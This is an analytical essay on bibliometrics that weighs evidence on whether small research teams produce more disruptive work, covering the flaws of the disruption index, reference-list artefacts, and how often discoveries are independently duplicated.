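Yu and colleagues make it possible to compare how strongly team size and other traits of a paper are associated with disruption. Their main interest is knowledge independence, the share of a paper's references that cite none of its other references minus the share that cite at least one. A paper with 20 references, 15 of which cite none of the others, scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. They standardize every numerical variable, so each coefficient gives the change in disruption, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that variable.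 Their regressions cover 9.9 million papers in Web of Science and 19.9 million in SciSciNet, and all adjust for discipline and year.

| Coefficient | Web of Science | SciSciNet |
|---|---|---|
| Team size, no further controls | −0.0123 | −0.0203 |
| Team size, controlling for knowledge independence | −0.0080 | −0.0096 |
| Team size, all controls | −0.0030 | −0.0078 |
| Knowledge independence, all controls | 0.2768 | 0.2300 |

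With all controls, the coefficient for knowledge independence in Web of Science is about 90 times as large as the one for team size. This comparison may understate the effect of team size, because small teams tend to draw on independent sources, and this may be one reason they are disruptive. Controlling for knowledge independence would then remove part of that effect. The figures without further controls better estimate how well team size predicts a paper's disruption. Even so, a coefficient of −0.0123 means that team size accounts for at most 0.015% of the variation in disruption beyond what discipline and year explain.

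The main disruption measure here leaves out N_k, so it is the local displacement score d rather than D. Team size enters as a plain count, so a few papers with hundreds or thousands of authors can increase its standard deviation and flatten a straight line fitted through the data. The difference between one author and five could therefore be larger than the coefficient suggests. Knowledge independence has a large coefficient partly because of how disruption is measured. If a paper's references all cite one another, later papers on the subject are likely to cite at least one of them too, which lowers the disruption score. The coefficient therefore does not show that researchers could make their work more disruptive by choosing unconnected sources.

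A coefficient this small is compatible with solo authors being 72% more likely to reach the top 5%, because the coefficient describes papers in general and the 72% describes rare ones. Both figures make team size a poor guide to any single paper and weaken the inference from small teams to hard-to-replace work. If the correlation between small team size and disruption is 0.01 to 0.02, and the correlation between disruption and less duplication is 0.3, their product is 0.003 to 0.006. Almost any tendency of small teams to choose projects that many other people could do would outweigh it.

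## Whether the small-team effect is an artefact of longer reference lists

Larger teams tend to write papers with longer reference lists, and a longer list tends to lower a paper's disruption score (D). Small teams might therefore score higher simply because they cite less. Researchers have argued about this since 2023. In October 2026 Huang and Xie went further and reported that, after correcting for list length, larger teams are more disruptive than small ones. If they are right, the first step in the argument from small teams has the direction of the effect backwards.

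### How a longer list lowers the score

In the earlier worked example, 60 later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references, which gives a D of 0.2. Suppose the focal paper had cited a few more sources. Of the 60 papers, 20 also cite one of the added sources, so they move from N_i to N_j and both counts become 40. Another 100 papers cite the added sources but not the focal paper, so N_k grows from 120 to 220. D is now (40 − 40) / 300 = 0, although the paper's findings and later readers have not changed.

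Most of the drop in D here comes from papers moving from N_i to N_j. If only N_k had grown, D would have been 40/300, or 0.13. Growth in N_k brings positive and negative scores closer to zero but cannot change their sign, whereas moving papers from N_i to N_j can. Wu and colleagues found in their preprint that disruption also falls with team size when they leave N_k out of the formula. That check removes the dilution caused by N_k but does not address the movement of papers from N_i to N_j.

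Huang and Xie measured the effect of list length in 47 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Average D falls steeply as lists grow, turns negative at about 11 references and levels off at about 30. To see how much of this comes from the formula alone, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost exactly the same. Average D still fell with list length, by 0.0141 compared with 0.0165 in the real data. This is good evidence that N_k dilutes the scores. The shuffle is a poor test of moves from N_i to N_j, because in a shuffled network almost no paper cites both the focal paper and one of its references.

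A fall of 0.0165 sounds negligible, but so is the team-size effect it might explain. Spread over some 25 references, it comes to about 0.0007 per reference. The same-author estimate in the 2017 preprint was a drop of 0.0016 between one author and ten. If ten-author papers had just two or three more references than solo papers, list length could account for all of it. (This is rough, since the two figures come from different databases.)

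Larger teams cite more overall. Comparing papers from the same decade, Huang and Xie estimate 0.3 to 0.5 extra references for each additional author. But in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, solo papers had the longest reference lists on average. In the 1980s they averaged 24.7 references, compared with 22.3 for papers with ten or more authors. Average list length therefore can't explain the small-team advantage in those decades, but very short lists still could, because they are especially common among solo papers and raise D the most.

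### Regressions that control for list length

In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) write the disruption index as D = d / (1 + R). The local displacement score d lies between −1 and 1, while the burden term R has no upper limit. They argue that R grows roughly in proportion to the average length of reference lists, so D drifts towards zero as scientists cite more. The average list grew from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. Teams grew over the same period, so researchers who ignore list length may attribute its effect to team size.

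They then fitted a regression to 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, predicting D over five years from team size, reference list length, citation count and publication year. Going from 5 references to 50 lowered D by about 0.06. Going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01, so the team-size effect had changed sign.

In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) repeated the analysis with 7.8 million articles from 1,000 journals, comparing each article with others from the same journal and year. D again rose with team size, but the difference between articles with 2 authors and those with 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they say is at the level of noise. Their position is therefore closer to saying that team size hardly matters than that large teams are more disruptive.

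The follow-up also includes a natural experiment on list length. In 2011 the journal PNAS introduced a long, online-only format called PNAS Plus alongside its ordinary articles. Authors chose the format, and the journal reviewed both kinds in the same way. Over the next five years, PNAS Plus articles averaged 57 references and ordinary ones 41, with similar team sizes and citation counts. The long articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in list length accounted for the whole gap. However, authors presumably chose the long format because they had more to report, so the two groups may also differ in content. The test also ignored the sign of D, so it supports the claim that long lists move scores closer to zero, but it doesn't show that they make papers look more developmental than disruptive.

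### The citation window

In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin and colleagues replied that the positive result came from the five-year citation window. Small teams' papers tend to be recognised late, so a short window misses much of their disruption. To test this, they fitted the 2023 regression to papers published in six different years between 1995 and 2019, counting citations up to 2020. They reproduced the positive effect for papers with five years of citations, but found a negative effect for those with ten years or more, even though the regression still controlled for the length of reference lists.

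Papers from 1995 and 2015 differ in more than their age, so the more convincing test is one that keeps the papers fixed. Lin and colleagues took 676,831 papers from 2005 and scored each over five years and over twenty, using the model from the follow-up. The team-size effect was again positive for the short window and negative for the long one. (If these citations also ended in 2020, the long window was really fifteen years.)

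The window can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2017 preprint, D falls with team size even with a five-year window, and Huang and Xie find the same in their uncorrected data for windows as short as two years. A short window gives a positive effect only when combined with the controls for list length and citations.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested these choices together with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of the defensible choices and looks at the spread of the results. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, and kept only papers whose references were all in the database. On these same papers, the original study's model gave an effect of −0.024 standard deviations of D per author and the model of Petersen and colleagues gave +0.006, so the choice of model was enough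 to produce the disagreement.

Of the 320 combinations, 222 gave a significant negative effect and 38 a significant positive one. The most influential choices were how to define the index and whether to compare papers by the same author. Controlling for list length raised the estimate by only 0.0013 on average, while comparing the same author's papers lowered it by 0.0075. The citation window also mattered little. Counting all citations up to 2023 instead of five years' worth raised the average estimate by 0.0017, whereas Lin and colleagues report a change in the opposite direction.

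Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they thought hard to defend, keeping those that compared papers by the same author, controlled for citation counts and used a window of at least ten years. Half of the remaining 60 models controlled for list length, and 58 of the 60 gave a significant negative effect. The average effect was −0.0091 standard deviations per author, so a paper by seven authors would score about 5% of a standard deviation below one by two. By comparison, authors at the 90th percentile for disruption scored 30% of a standard deviation above the median author. The number of significant results is somewhat inflated because a paper enters these regressions once for each of its authors in the sample.

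This is the best evidence in the exchange that the small-team effect remains after controlling for list length. But it excludes papers with fewer than ten references, where list length affects D most. The artefact could be large among papers with very short lists and small among the rest, which would fit both these results and Huang and Xie's.

Controlling for list length could also be a mistake, because someone with a radical idea may have few sources to cite. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index (a measure of a researcher's citation record), which started a new line of research and had six references. If small teams have short lists because their ideas draw less on earlier work, the control removes part of the real effect. But if the reason is unrelated to their ideas, such as journal conventions or fewer colleagues to cite, leaving out the control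 exaggerates the effect. Leibel and Bornmann could not decide between these possibilities, so they ran the models with and without the control.

### Deleting references until the lists match

Huang and Xie tried a more direct method, which they call reference balancing. They randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until each team size had the same distribution of list lengths as solo papers, then recalculated D. Before the deletions, D fell with team size at every citation window, but afterwards it rose at every window. Their main comparison uses papers from before 1990, and samples that extend into later decades gave similar results.

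Deleting references itself raises D. Huang and Xie acknowledge this and say that only the direction of the trend can be compared before and after the deletion. But the direction isn't reliable either, because the procedure deletes references only from papers with two or more authors. A deleted reference affects the score just as a gap in the database would. If larger teams lose more references, their scores will tend to rise more, whether or not their work was more disruptive.

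In the worked example, the paper had a D of 0 with the longer list, and deleting exactly the sources that its authors had added brings D back to 0.2. If those sources were padding, 0.2 is the better score. If the paper depended on them, the 20 later papers that cited it together with one of them reflect that dependence, and the deletion hides it. Random deletion removes both padding and sources that the paper depended on.

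The procedure may also have deleted too many references. Huang and Xie describe it as matching papers by team size, not by decade. Papers from the 1980s with ten or more authors could therefore have lost references even though their lists were already shorter, on average, than those of solo papers from the same decade. It would be cleaner to leave every list intact and compare papers with the same number of references.

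### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's other proposal is the one-reference index, or 1D. It applies the usual formula to the focal paper and a single reference, as if the paper had cited nothing else, and repeats this for every reference. With n references,

1D = (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n) / n,

where D_1 is the paper's score against its first reference, and so on. (In practice they estimate the average from 30 random draws per paper.) Adding a reference no longer enlarges a shared N_k or moves papers from N_i to N_j in the scores for the other references. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives each reference a weight equal to its citation count, but they report results only for the version with equal weights.

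On this measure, disruption rises with team size, from an average of 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The rise appears in all four broad domains of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. It is about 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than any team-size effect Leibel and Bornmann found for D. (A caption in the supplement puts the same rise at 0.019, which would be about 0.1 standard deviations. The two figures are hard to reconcile.)

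To show that 1D is the better measure, Huang and Xie tested whether it ranks prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones. The scores below are areas under the curve, where a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Set of celebrated papers | Papers | D | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
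| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

These are impressive results for a measure of importance, but prizes reward important work, which need not displace anything. The last row is the clearest case, because only 11% of the articles in the classification of *Science* breakthroughs mentioned earlier challenged the existing literature. A good measure of displacement should therefore give most of them low scores, so the 0.26 that looks like D's worst failure may be roughly correct.

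Another possibility is that 1D works so well here because it partly measures citations. If 90 later papers cite a reference but not the focal paper, a focal paper with 10 citations scores 10/100, or 0.1, against that reference, while one with 90 citations scores 90/180, or 0.5. Celebrated papers have far more citations than ordinary ones, so most of their scores will be high. Huang and Xie found that list length alone could not pick out the celebrated papers, but they did not report the same check for citation counts, which seem a much more likely alternative explanation.

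The same problem affects the team-size result, because larger teams' papers also receive more citations on average. The extra citations alone could make 1D rise with team size.

### Why obscure references raise 1D

Lin and colleagues replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main objection is that most references can almost never produce a negative score.

Let F be the number of later papers that cite the focal paper, C the number that cite a given reference, and J the number that cite both. Then F − J papers cite only the focal paper and C − J cite only the reference, so the score against that reference is

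((F − J) − J) / (F + C − J) = (F − 2J) / (F + C − J).

The score is negative only if J is more than half of F. J cannot be larger than C, since every paper that cites both also cites the reference. So a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper always gives a positive score, however closely the two papers are related.

The score also has a floor of 1 − 2C/F, which it reaches when every paper that cites the reference also cites the focal paper (J = C). Suppose the focal paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the focal paper, which is as developmental as the relationship can be, the score is 0.8.

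Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and 1D gives them equal weight. Suppose the paper in the original version of the worked example has two references. Later papers cite the well-known one 130 times, 20 of them together with the focal paper, so the score against it is 40/190, or 0.21. They cite the obscure one 10 times, never together with the focal paper, so the score against it is 80/90, or 0.89. D is 0.2, as before, while 1D is 0.55. If the paper had nine such obscure references instead of one, each cited by different later papers, D would fall to 0.14 and 1D would rise to 0.82.

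So 1D may have replaced a penalty for long lists with a reward for them. Lin and colleagues found that 1D rises with list length among 9.4 million journal articles when they hold team size constant. Huang and Xie concede in their supplement that 1D rises with list length over much of the range, though they suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of relationships. Since larger teams cite more papers, list length could account for part of 1D's rise with team size. Huang and Xie don't report whether 1D still rises with team size among papers with equally long lists.

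The algebra applies mainly to famous papers, because a reference can give a paper a negative score unless the paper has more than twice as many citations as the reference. Most papers have far fewer citations than their best-known sources. The argument is therefore a strong objection to the prize test but a weaker one to the team-size result, which depends on millions of ordinary papers.

### The Bose–Einstein condensate papers

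Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the creation of the Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. Einstein predicted it in the 1920s. In 1995 a group led by Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman produced the first condensate in a dilute gas, using rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards Wolfgang Ketterle's group, in a paper by Davis and colleagues, made one more than a hundred times larger from sodium atoms. A third group reported evidence of condensation in lithium the same year. The discovery won the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics.

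The sodium paper has a D of −0.55, which places it among the most developmental papers in science, but a 1D of +0.61. The two differ because 1D weights every reference equally, so high scores against some technical papers on trapping atoms outweigh the negative score against the discovery that the sodium paper extended. It scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, because later authors usually cite the two together. It scores −0.04 against the lithium paper, which has more than 2,000. But it scores +0.89 against a paper on a magnetic trap, with about 350 citations, and +0.96 against one on an optical trap, with about 150.

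D gives the more sensible answer here, at least on whether the sodium paper displaced the rubidium one. The example is weaker evidence about the two measures in general, because Wu and colleagues had already used the sodium paper in 2017 to illustrate developmental work, so they picked it knowing that D gave the answer they expected.

Lin and colleagues also looked at 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers. D is negative for 107 of them, and 1D is positive for 106 of those 107. Lin and colleagues interpret this as 1D misclassifying developmental discoveries. Their interpretation assumes the sign of D is correct, which is part of what Huang and Xie dispute, though the algebra gives good reason to distrust such uniformly positive scores.

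Their reanalysis of the prize test is more persuasive. They tried to pick out the Nobel papers from 50,000 random ones using the absolute value of D, which ignores whether a paper is disruptive or developmental. This raised the area under the curve from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. A measure can therefore get better at finding prize-winning papers by discarding the information that distinguishes disruption from development, so 1D's high score on the test is no evidence that it measures disruption.

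The criticism in the answer applies only to the version of 1D that weights references equally, not to the version weighted by citations, which goes unmentioned. Lin and colleagues give approximate citation counts for four of the sodium paper's twelve references. The average score against those four is about +0.3 with equal weights and about −0.3 with citation weights, so the weighted index might well have classified the sodium paper as developmental too. The weighted index would also fit Lin and colleagues' view that D measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference. Neither side has reported whether the weighted 1D rises or falls with team size.

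### Papers with equally long lists

Lin and colleagues also deny that D depends on list length. Their earlier paper on what D measures argued that it does not, once the local displacement score and the fame of the most-cited reference are held fixed. They supported this with papers whose local displacement scores were all between 0 and 0.05. But moving papers from N_i to N_j changes the local displacement score, so holding that score fixed excludes half the problem from the test. Lin and colleagues also suggested using only the sign of D to reduce the influence of list length, which would help with the dilution but not with these moves.

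In their October answer, Lin and colleagues report that D shows no consistent trend with reference list length among journal articles with the same team size. This contradicts Huang and Xie, who found that D falls steeply as lists get longer in every team-size group, and neither paper resolves the conflict. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles published up to 2015, while Huang and Xie used all kinds of publications up to 2019 with at least five references.

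The most useful test in the answer avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues made separate comparisons among papers with exactly 20, 30 and 40 references. At each length, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% with the lowest D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. List length cannot explain this result, and the test deletes nothing and uses no new index. The result is good evidence that large teams produce more strongly developmental work.

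The argument from small teams is that they produce more of the strongly disruptive papers, but Lin and colleagues do not report a matching test for the 5% of papers with the highest D. Large teams could have more papers at both ends of the scale, because more citations tend to push D away from zero in either direction and larger teams' papers have more citations. Suppose 4% of solo papers fall in the bottom 5% and 4% in the top 5%, while for large teams both figures are 7%. The October test would then come out exactly as it did, even though large teams were producing more of the strongly disruptive papers. The figure of 72% for solo authors' advantage does concern the top 5%, but it has no control for the length of reference lists.

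### What remains of the first link

The average effect of larger teams on D is probably negative, as the 2019 study reported, but very small. Longer reference lists distort D and may well explain part of the small-team advantage in the raw data, especially among papers with few references. Among papers with at least ten references, small teams still score higher in nearly all of Leibel and Bornmann's plausible models. Huang and Xie's opposite result depends on one method that raises larger teams' scores by construction and another that gives higher scores to papers with long reference lists and high citation counts.

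Leibel and Bornmann's average estimate converts to a correlation of about 0.025 between small team size and disruption. This is slightly higher than the earlier 0.01 to 0.02, but other differences between small and large teams could outweigh it just as easily. If Huang and Xie are right after all, the argument would instead imply that large teams' work is harder to replace.

A better test would take papers from the same field and year, with equally long reference lists and similar citation counts, and compare small and large teams' shares of the most disruptive 5%. Even if small teams had a clear advantage, the result would not show whether disruptive discoveries have fewer independent duplicates.

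## Which discoveries attract independent duplicates

Two teams are more likely to make the same discovery at about the same time if it looked important beforehand, and researchers have found no better predictor. Most of the evidence comes from structural biology, where the records are unusually good. This evidence suggests that a disruptive paper could have had many rivals or almost none, depending on whether others already knew the question mattered.

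### Counting duplicates

The oldest way to measure how often discoveries are duplicated is to ask scientists. Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974) describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 American academics, more than 60% of whom had at some point seen another scientist publish their discovery first. That figure covers whole careers, so Clancy estimates the rate per project from the 1.2% who said this had already happened to their current work. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, another scientist publishes first on about 2.5% of projects.

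Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified independent duplicates from records instead of people's memories. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. This archive keeps the structure secret until release, usually two to six months after the upload. If a second team uploads the same or a very similar protein before the first team's release, the two teams almost certainly worked independently.

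A team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University uploaded the same structure a week later. The Irvine paper came out in June, while the Leiden paper was still under review. The Leiden team noted that the two proteins fitted together in an "essentially identical" way in both structures. Hill and Stein found that about 5% of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017 were in a race like this one, and estimated that a project had a 2.9% chance of losing such a race.

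Scientists who regard two papers as the same discovery tend to cite them side by side, so Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, wrote a program to find papers cited this way. According to Clancy, it found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. A pair could be included only if each paper had at least five citations and the program had the full text of at least three papers that cited them together. An earlier list, in Bikard (2013), *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, had only 578 simultaneous discoveries. These lists are useful for studying known twins, but they can't show how common twins are.

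Clancy also describes a study closer to conceptual work, in which Painter and colleagues tracked new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. Most of these terms came with ideas borrowed from other fields. Of the 3,488 terms that stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may share an author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is a more plausible rate of independent duplication.

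All of these methods miss duplicates that nobody has connected, and theoretical work may have many of them. In 1996 Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster published what they thought was a new result about choosing between forecasts. According to The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006), they then learned that people had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, and Vohra said that none of them had realised it was not original. This case is presumably famous because it is extreme, but it shows that a result can look like a singleton for decades even though several people have found it.

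### Importance that people can see in advance

Discoveries with duplicates get more citations. In Hill and Stein's data, protein structures in a race averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other structures. Part of this gap may exist because many of the other structures are follow-up work on proteins that somebody had already solved. The bigger problem is that citations come after the discoveries, so the gap doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen their importance.

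Hill and Stein (2025) dealt with this in a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, by predicting citations from facts that scientists could have known before they started work. For 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, they assembled more than 4,000 variables, including the protein's source organism, the gene that codes for it, and how many papers had already discussed it. They then used a statistical model to select the variables that best predicted how highly a paper would rank for citations over three years. Papers on human proteins and on heavily studied proteins tended to rank higher. Hill and Stein call the predicted rank the project's potential.

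They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential structures were in a race. For high-potential structures the probability was 3.8 percentage points higher, an increase of more than 60%. Clancy describes a version of this analysis that compared potential with the number of groups working on each protein, and that relationship was also strongly positive. The most popular protein had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. (Some of those groups presumably started after the first structure was public, so the races are better evidence of independent rivals.)

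Even so, potential and year of upload together explain only about 1% of the variation in whether a protein attracts a race. Races are rare, which makes them hard to predict, and the measure of potential is crude. It captures about 18% of the variation in citation rank, and a biologist choosing a project knows much more about a protein than its organism and publication record. The importance scientists saw in a protein at the time therefore probably affects duplication more than these numbers suggest.

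Studies in other fields provide some supporting evidence. Hagstrom found that scientists whose work was cited often were more likely to have lost a discovery to a rival, and Clancy notes that this held after adjusting for how many papers they had published. Clancy also cites Cotropia and Schwartz, who studied 1.4 million US patents and found that the more valuable a patent was, the more likely an examiner was to use it later to reject someone else's application as not new. But both studies measure importance after the fact.

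Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how promising a project sounded. Respondents expected more competition for the promising ones. This is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to structural biology, though scientists are not very good at estimating competition. In the survey for *Scooped!*, structural biologists put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%. The actual rate for the most comparable projects in the archive was 8%.

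Announcing a problem also seems to produce duplicates. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied the companies that develop technical standards for mobile phones. At meetings about every two months, the companies all received the same information about what the next technology had to do. If inventors filed two patents after the same meeting, the chance that an examiner would treat one as an obstacle to the other rose by 0.01 percentage points, which roughly doubled it, since the average for all pairs of patents was about 0.01%. The effect was larger if the inventors had attended in person, but this is weaker evidence about independent discovery because people at a meeting can pick up each other's ideas.

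### The chance that nobody else makes the discovery in 20 years

Clancy uses the rates from these studies to ask what would have happened without the original authors. At a constant rate of 2% a year, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery in 20 years is 67%, and at 3% it is 54%. He then supposes that an important idea has a rate of 10%, which gives only 12%. (The 10% is an illustration. None of the studies measured it.)

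The calculation is sensitive to how long the risk of losing to a rival lasts. Clancy assumes a project takes a year. If it takes two, a 2–3% risk per project is 1–1.5% a year, and the chance that nobody else makes the discovery in 20 years rises to 74–82%.

For structural biology, by contrast, the estimate of duplication needs an upward correction, because Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only the few months between upload and release. If that period averages four months, the rate is about 8.5% a year. At that rate, the chance that nobody else solves the protein within 20 years is only 17%.

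The earlier stages of a project suggest a rate in between. Hill and Stein also identified some teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet uploaded a structure when a rival released one. There were 1,778 of these cases, compared with 979 in which the losing team had already uploaded. Counting both would raise the chance of losing from 2.9% to about 8%, but this covers roughly two years of work, so the rate is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that nobody else solves the protein in 20 years is 44%. The true chance is probably lower, because teams that gave up after losing early never uploaded anything and do not appear in the data.

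So a typical protein structure looks more replaceable than Clancy's 54–67% implies. It is much less clear that any of these rates would hold for 20 years. Two teams often finish at about the same time because the same event, such as a new instrument or an announcement like those at the phone-standards meetings, prompted both to start. A rate measured around the time of a discovery may therefore be a temporary peak.

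Suppose that a discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year for three years, after which people lose interest in the problem and the chance drops to 1% a year. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years is then 0.9^3 × 0.99^17, or 61%. Someone who measured the rate in the first year and assumed it was constant would have estimated 12%. Such a drop in interest seems less likely for proteins, because an unsolved protein remains an obvious target, and more likely in fields where a question can go out of fashion before anyone answers it.

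### Known problems and overlooked ones

Clancy concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its most important ideas but not in the details. He makes an exception for work whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. This exception matters a great deal for disruptive research, because people usually identify disruptive papers by looking back.

The structure of the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 is an extreme case of a problem whose importance was obvious in advance. The first paper on it received more than 10,000 citations in five years, and any structural biologist could have predicted its popularity without a statistical model. The structure of DNA was also a known problem, while Shannon's information theory seems to have answered an overlooked one. Neither the effect of these discoveries on later research nor their disruption scores would show which of them had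 close rivals.

Disruptive discoveries about known problems could be much easier to replace than those about overlooked problems. Suppose that someone else has a 10% chance each year of making a given discovery if it concerns a known problem, and a 1% chance if it concerns an overlooked one. After 20 years, the chance that nobody else has made the discovery is 12% for a known problem and 82% for an overlooked one. The average across disruptive papers is 26% if four in five address known problems, and 68% if only one in five does. Whether disruptive work is harder to replace than other work therefore depends on how much of it addresses known problems.

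Hill and Stein's method could be used to test whether disruptive work tends to have few competitors. Researchers could predict each paper's citations from what people knew before the work began, then check whether the papers that turned out to be disruptive had looked promising. If most had not, that would be decent evidence that disruptive work does tend to have few competitors. The prediction would need to be much better than the one for proteins, because when a model leaves most of the variation in citations unexplained, a paper with low predicted potential may still have looked important to everyone in its field.

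The number of people who could have done the work and had reason to think it worth doing is a better predictor of independent duplicates than a discovery's current fame. Once a discovery has become important, it's easy to assume either that everyone must have been looking for it or that only a genius could have found it.

### Team size and duplication

Small teams tend to draw on older and less popular sources, which suggests that they may work on overlooked problems more often than large teams do. If so, their discoveries should have fewer duplicates. No published study seems to have been designed to test this.

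The closest evidence comes from the descriptive statistics in *Scooped!*, where projects in a race averaged 7.12 authors and other projects averaged 7.45. Teams with a known rival were therefore slightly smaller, the opposite of what the argument from small teams predicts.

The difference is tiny but too large to be chance, since its standard error is 0.08. It corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.015 between small team size and being in a race, about as weak as the correlation between small team size and disruption. Hill and Stein made this comparison to describe their sample, so they did not adjust it for year, country or type of protein. Teams in races were more often from Asia and less often from North America, and labs in different countries may list authors differently. The importance of the protein probably doesn't explain the result, because papers on the highest-potential structures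 had about one more author than papers on the lowest-potential ones.

This comparison does not show that small teams' work is easier to replace in general. Papers in this field have about seven authors on average, so it has little bearing on people who work alone or in pairs. Structural biologists also mostly choose from targets that everyone knows about, so small teams have little chance to benefit from noticing a question that others have missed. Still, the comparison is the only direct evidence available, and it does not support the idea that small teams have fewer rivals.

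Patents could provide another test because they name their inventors. Kang and Bekkers had those names but did not include the number of inventors in their analysis.

Bikard suggests using twin papers to study team size. If a small team and a large team make the same discovery, its potential is nearly identical in both cases, so any difference in how later researchers use the two papers must come from something else, possibly the teams. He cites the 2019 paper by Wu and colleagues as part of the debate that such comparisons could advance. The comparisons could help show whether a discovery is more disruptive when a small team makes it, but not whether small teams' discoveries are less likely to have duplicates, because every paper in his dataset has one. To test that, researchers would need to add singletons from the same fields and years that had looked equally promising beforehand.

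## How a duplicate discovery lowers a paper's disruption score

If a paper cites another paper that reports the same discovery, the citing paper's score on the disruption index (D) can fall from the top of the scale to the bottom. This biases any attempt to find out whether disruptive work has fewer duplicates by scoring papers and counting their duplicates. High-scoring papers would have fewer known duplicates even if rivals were just as likely to make disruptive discoveries as any others.

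### What a single citation can do

Suppose papers A and B report the same discovery, and the same 100 later papers cite both of them but no earlier work. If neither A nor B cites the other, each has an N_i of 100 and a D of 1.

Now suppose B cites A, perhaps because A came out while B was under review. A is now one of B's references, so all 100 later papers count as citing both B and one of its references. They move from N_i to N_j, and B's score falls to −1. A keeps its score of 1 unless it also cites B, in which case its score falls to −1 too.

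Readers rarely cite twins this consistently. If A and B have equally many citations, and a share s of the papers that cite B also cite A, B's score is

D = (1 − 2s) / (2 − s).

This gives B a score of −0.5 if 80% of the papers that cite B also cite A, and 0 if half of them do. Even if no paper cites both, B scores only 0.5, because the papers that cite A alone count towards B's N_k.

The size of the drop also depends on which twin is cited more. If B has 100 citations and A has 20, all from papers that also cite B, then citing A lowers B's score from 1 to 0.6. If instead A has 100 citations and B has 20, all from papers that also cite A, B's score falls to −0.2. Turing's 1937 paper may have benefited from being the more cited twin. It cites Church's earlier equivalent result but still has a D of 0.71, and according to Lin and colleagues, its most-cited reference is a paper by Gödel, not Church's.

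For an ordinary paper, the raw change is small. If 9,900 other papers cite B's sources without citing B, citing A moves B's score only from 0.01 to −0.01. But most scores are close to zero, so even this is a large change in percentile.

None of this happens if B doesn't cite A because its team didn't know about A or learned of it too late. The Leiden team in the protein race mentioned earlier had time to compare its structure with the Irvine one, so its paper is the kind whose score would fall.

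### The J/ψ and Higgs papers

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) showed that this problem affects some of the best-known discoveries in physics. One is the J/ψ meson, a particle that did not fit the three-quark model of the time. Two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced it on 11 November 1974, then published their papers in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters* and cited each other.

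According to *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), these mutual citations moved the two papers from the top 1–4% for D to the bottom 1%. The discovery and its reception are the same in both calculations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the citations.

When only one twin paper cites the other, their disruption scores can differ widely, as they do for the two papers on the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published it in 1964, and Peter Higgs followed with his own version weeks later. In *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, a summary of their study, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn give the first paper a D of 0.15, in the top 2.8%, and Higgs's a D of −0.27, in the bottom 0.1%. Englert and Higgs shared the 2013 Nobel Prize for this work.

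If the two papers were equally cited and no other references mattered, a score of −0.27 would mean that about 68% of the papers citing Higgs also cited Englert and Brout. The real papers have other references and different citation counts, but the calculation shows that a fairly ordinary rate of citing the two papers together can produce such a score.

The sodium paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, the standard example of developmental work, may also be partly a case of duplicate discovery. Several groups reached condensation in 1995, and the paper's low score comes mostly from citing the first group's result.

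### Measuring disruption with walks through the citation network

Kim and colleagues designed the embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM), which depends less on any one citation. It uses a technique from language software, which learns what words mean from the words around them. In place of sentences, EDM uses random walks through the citation network. A program starts at a paper, follows one of its citation links at random, and repeats this from each paper it reaches.

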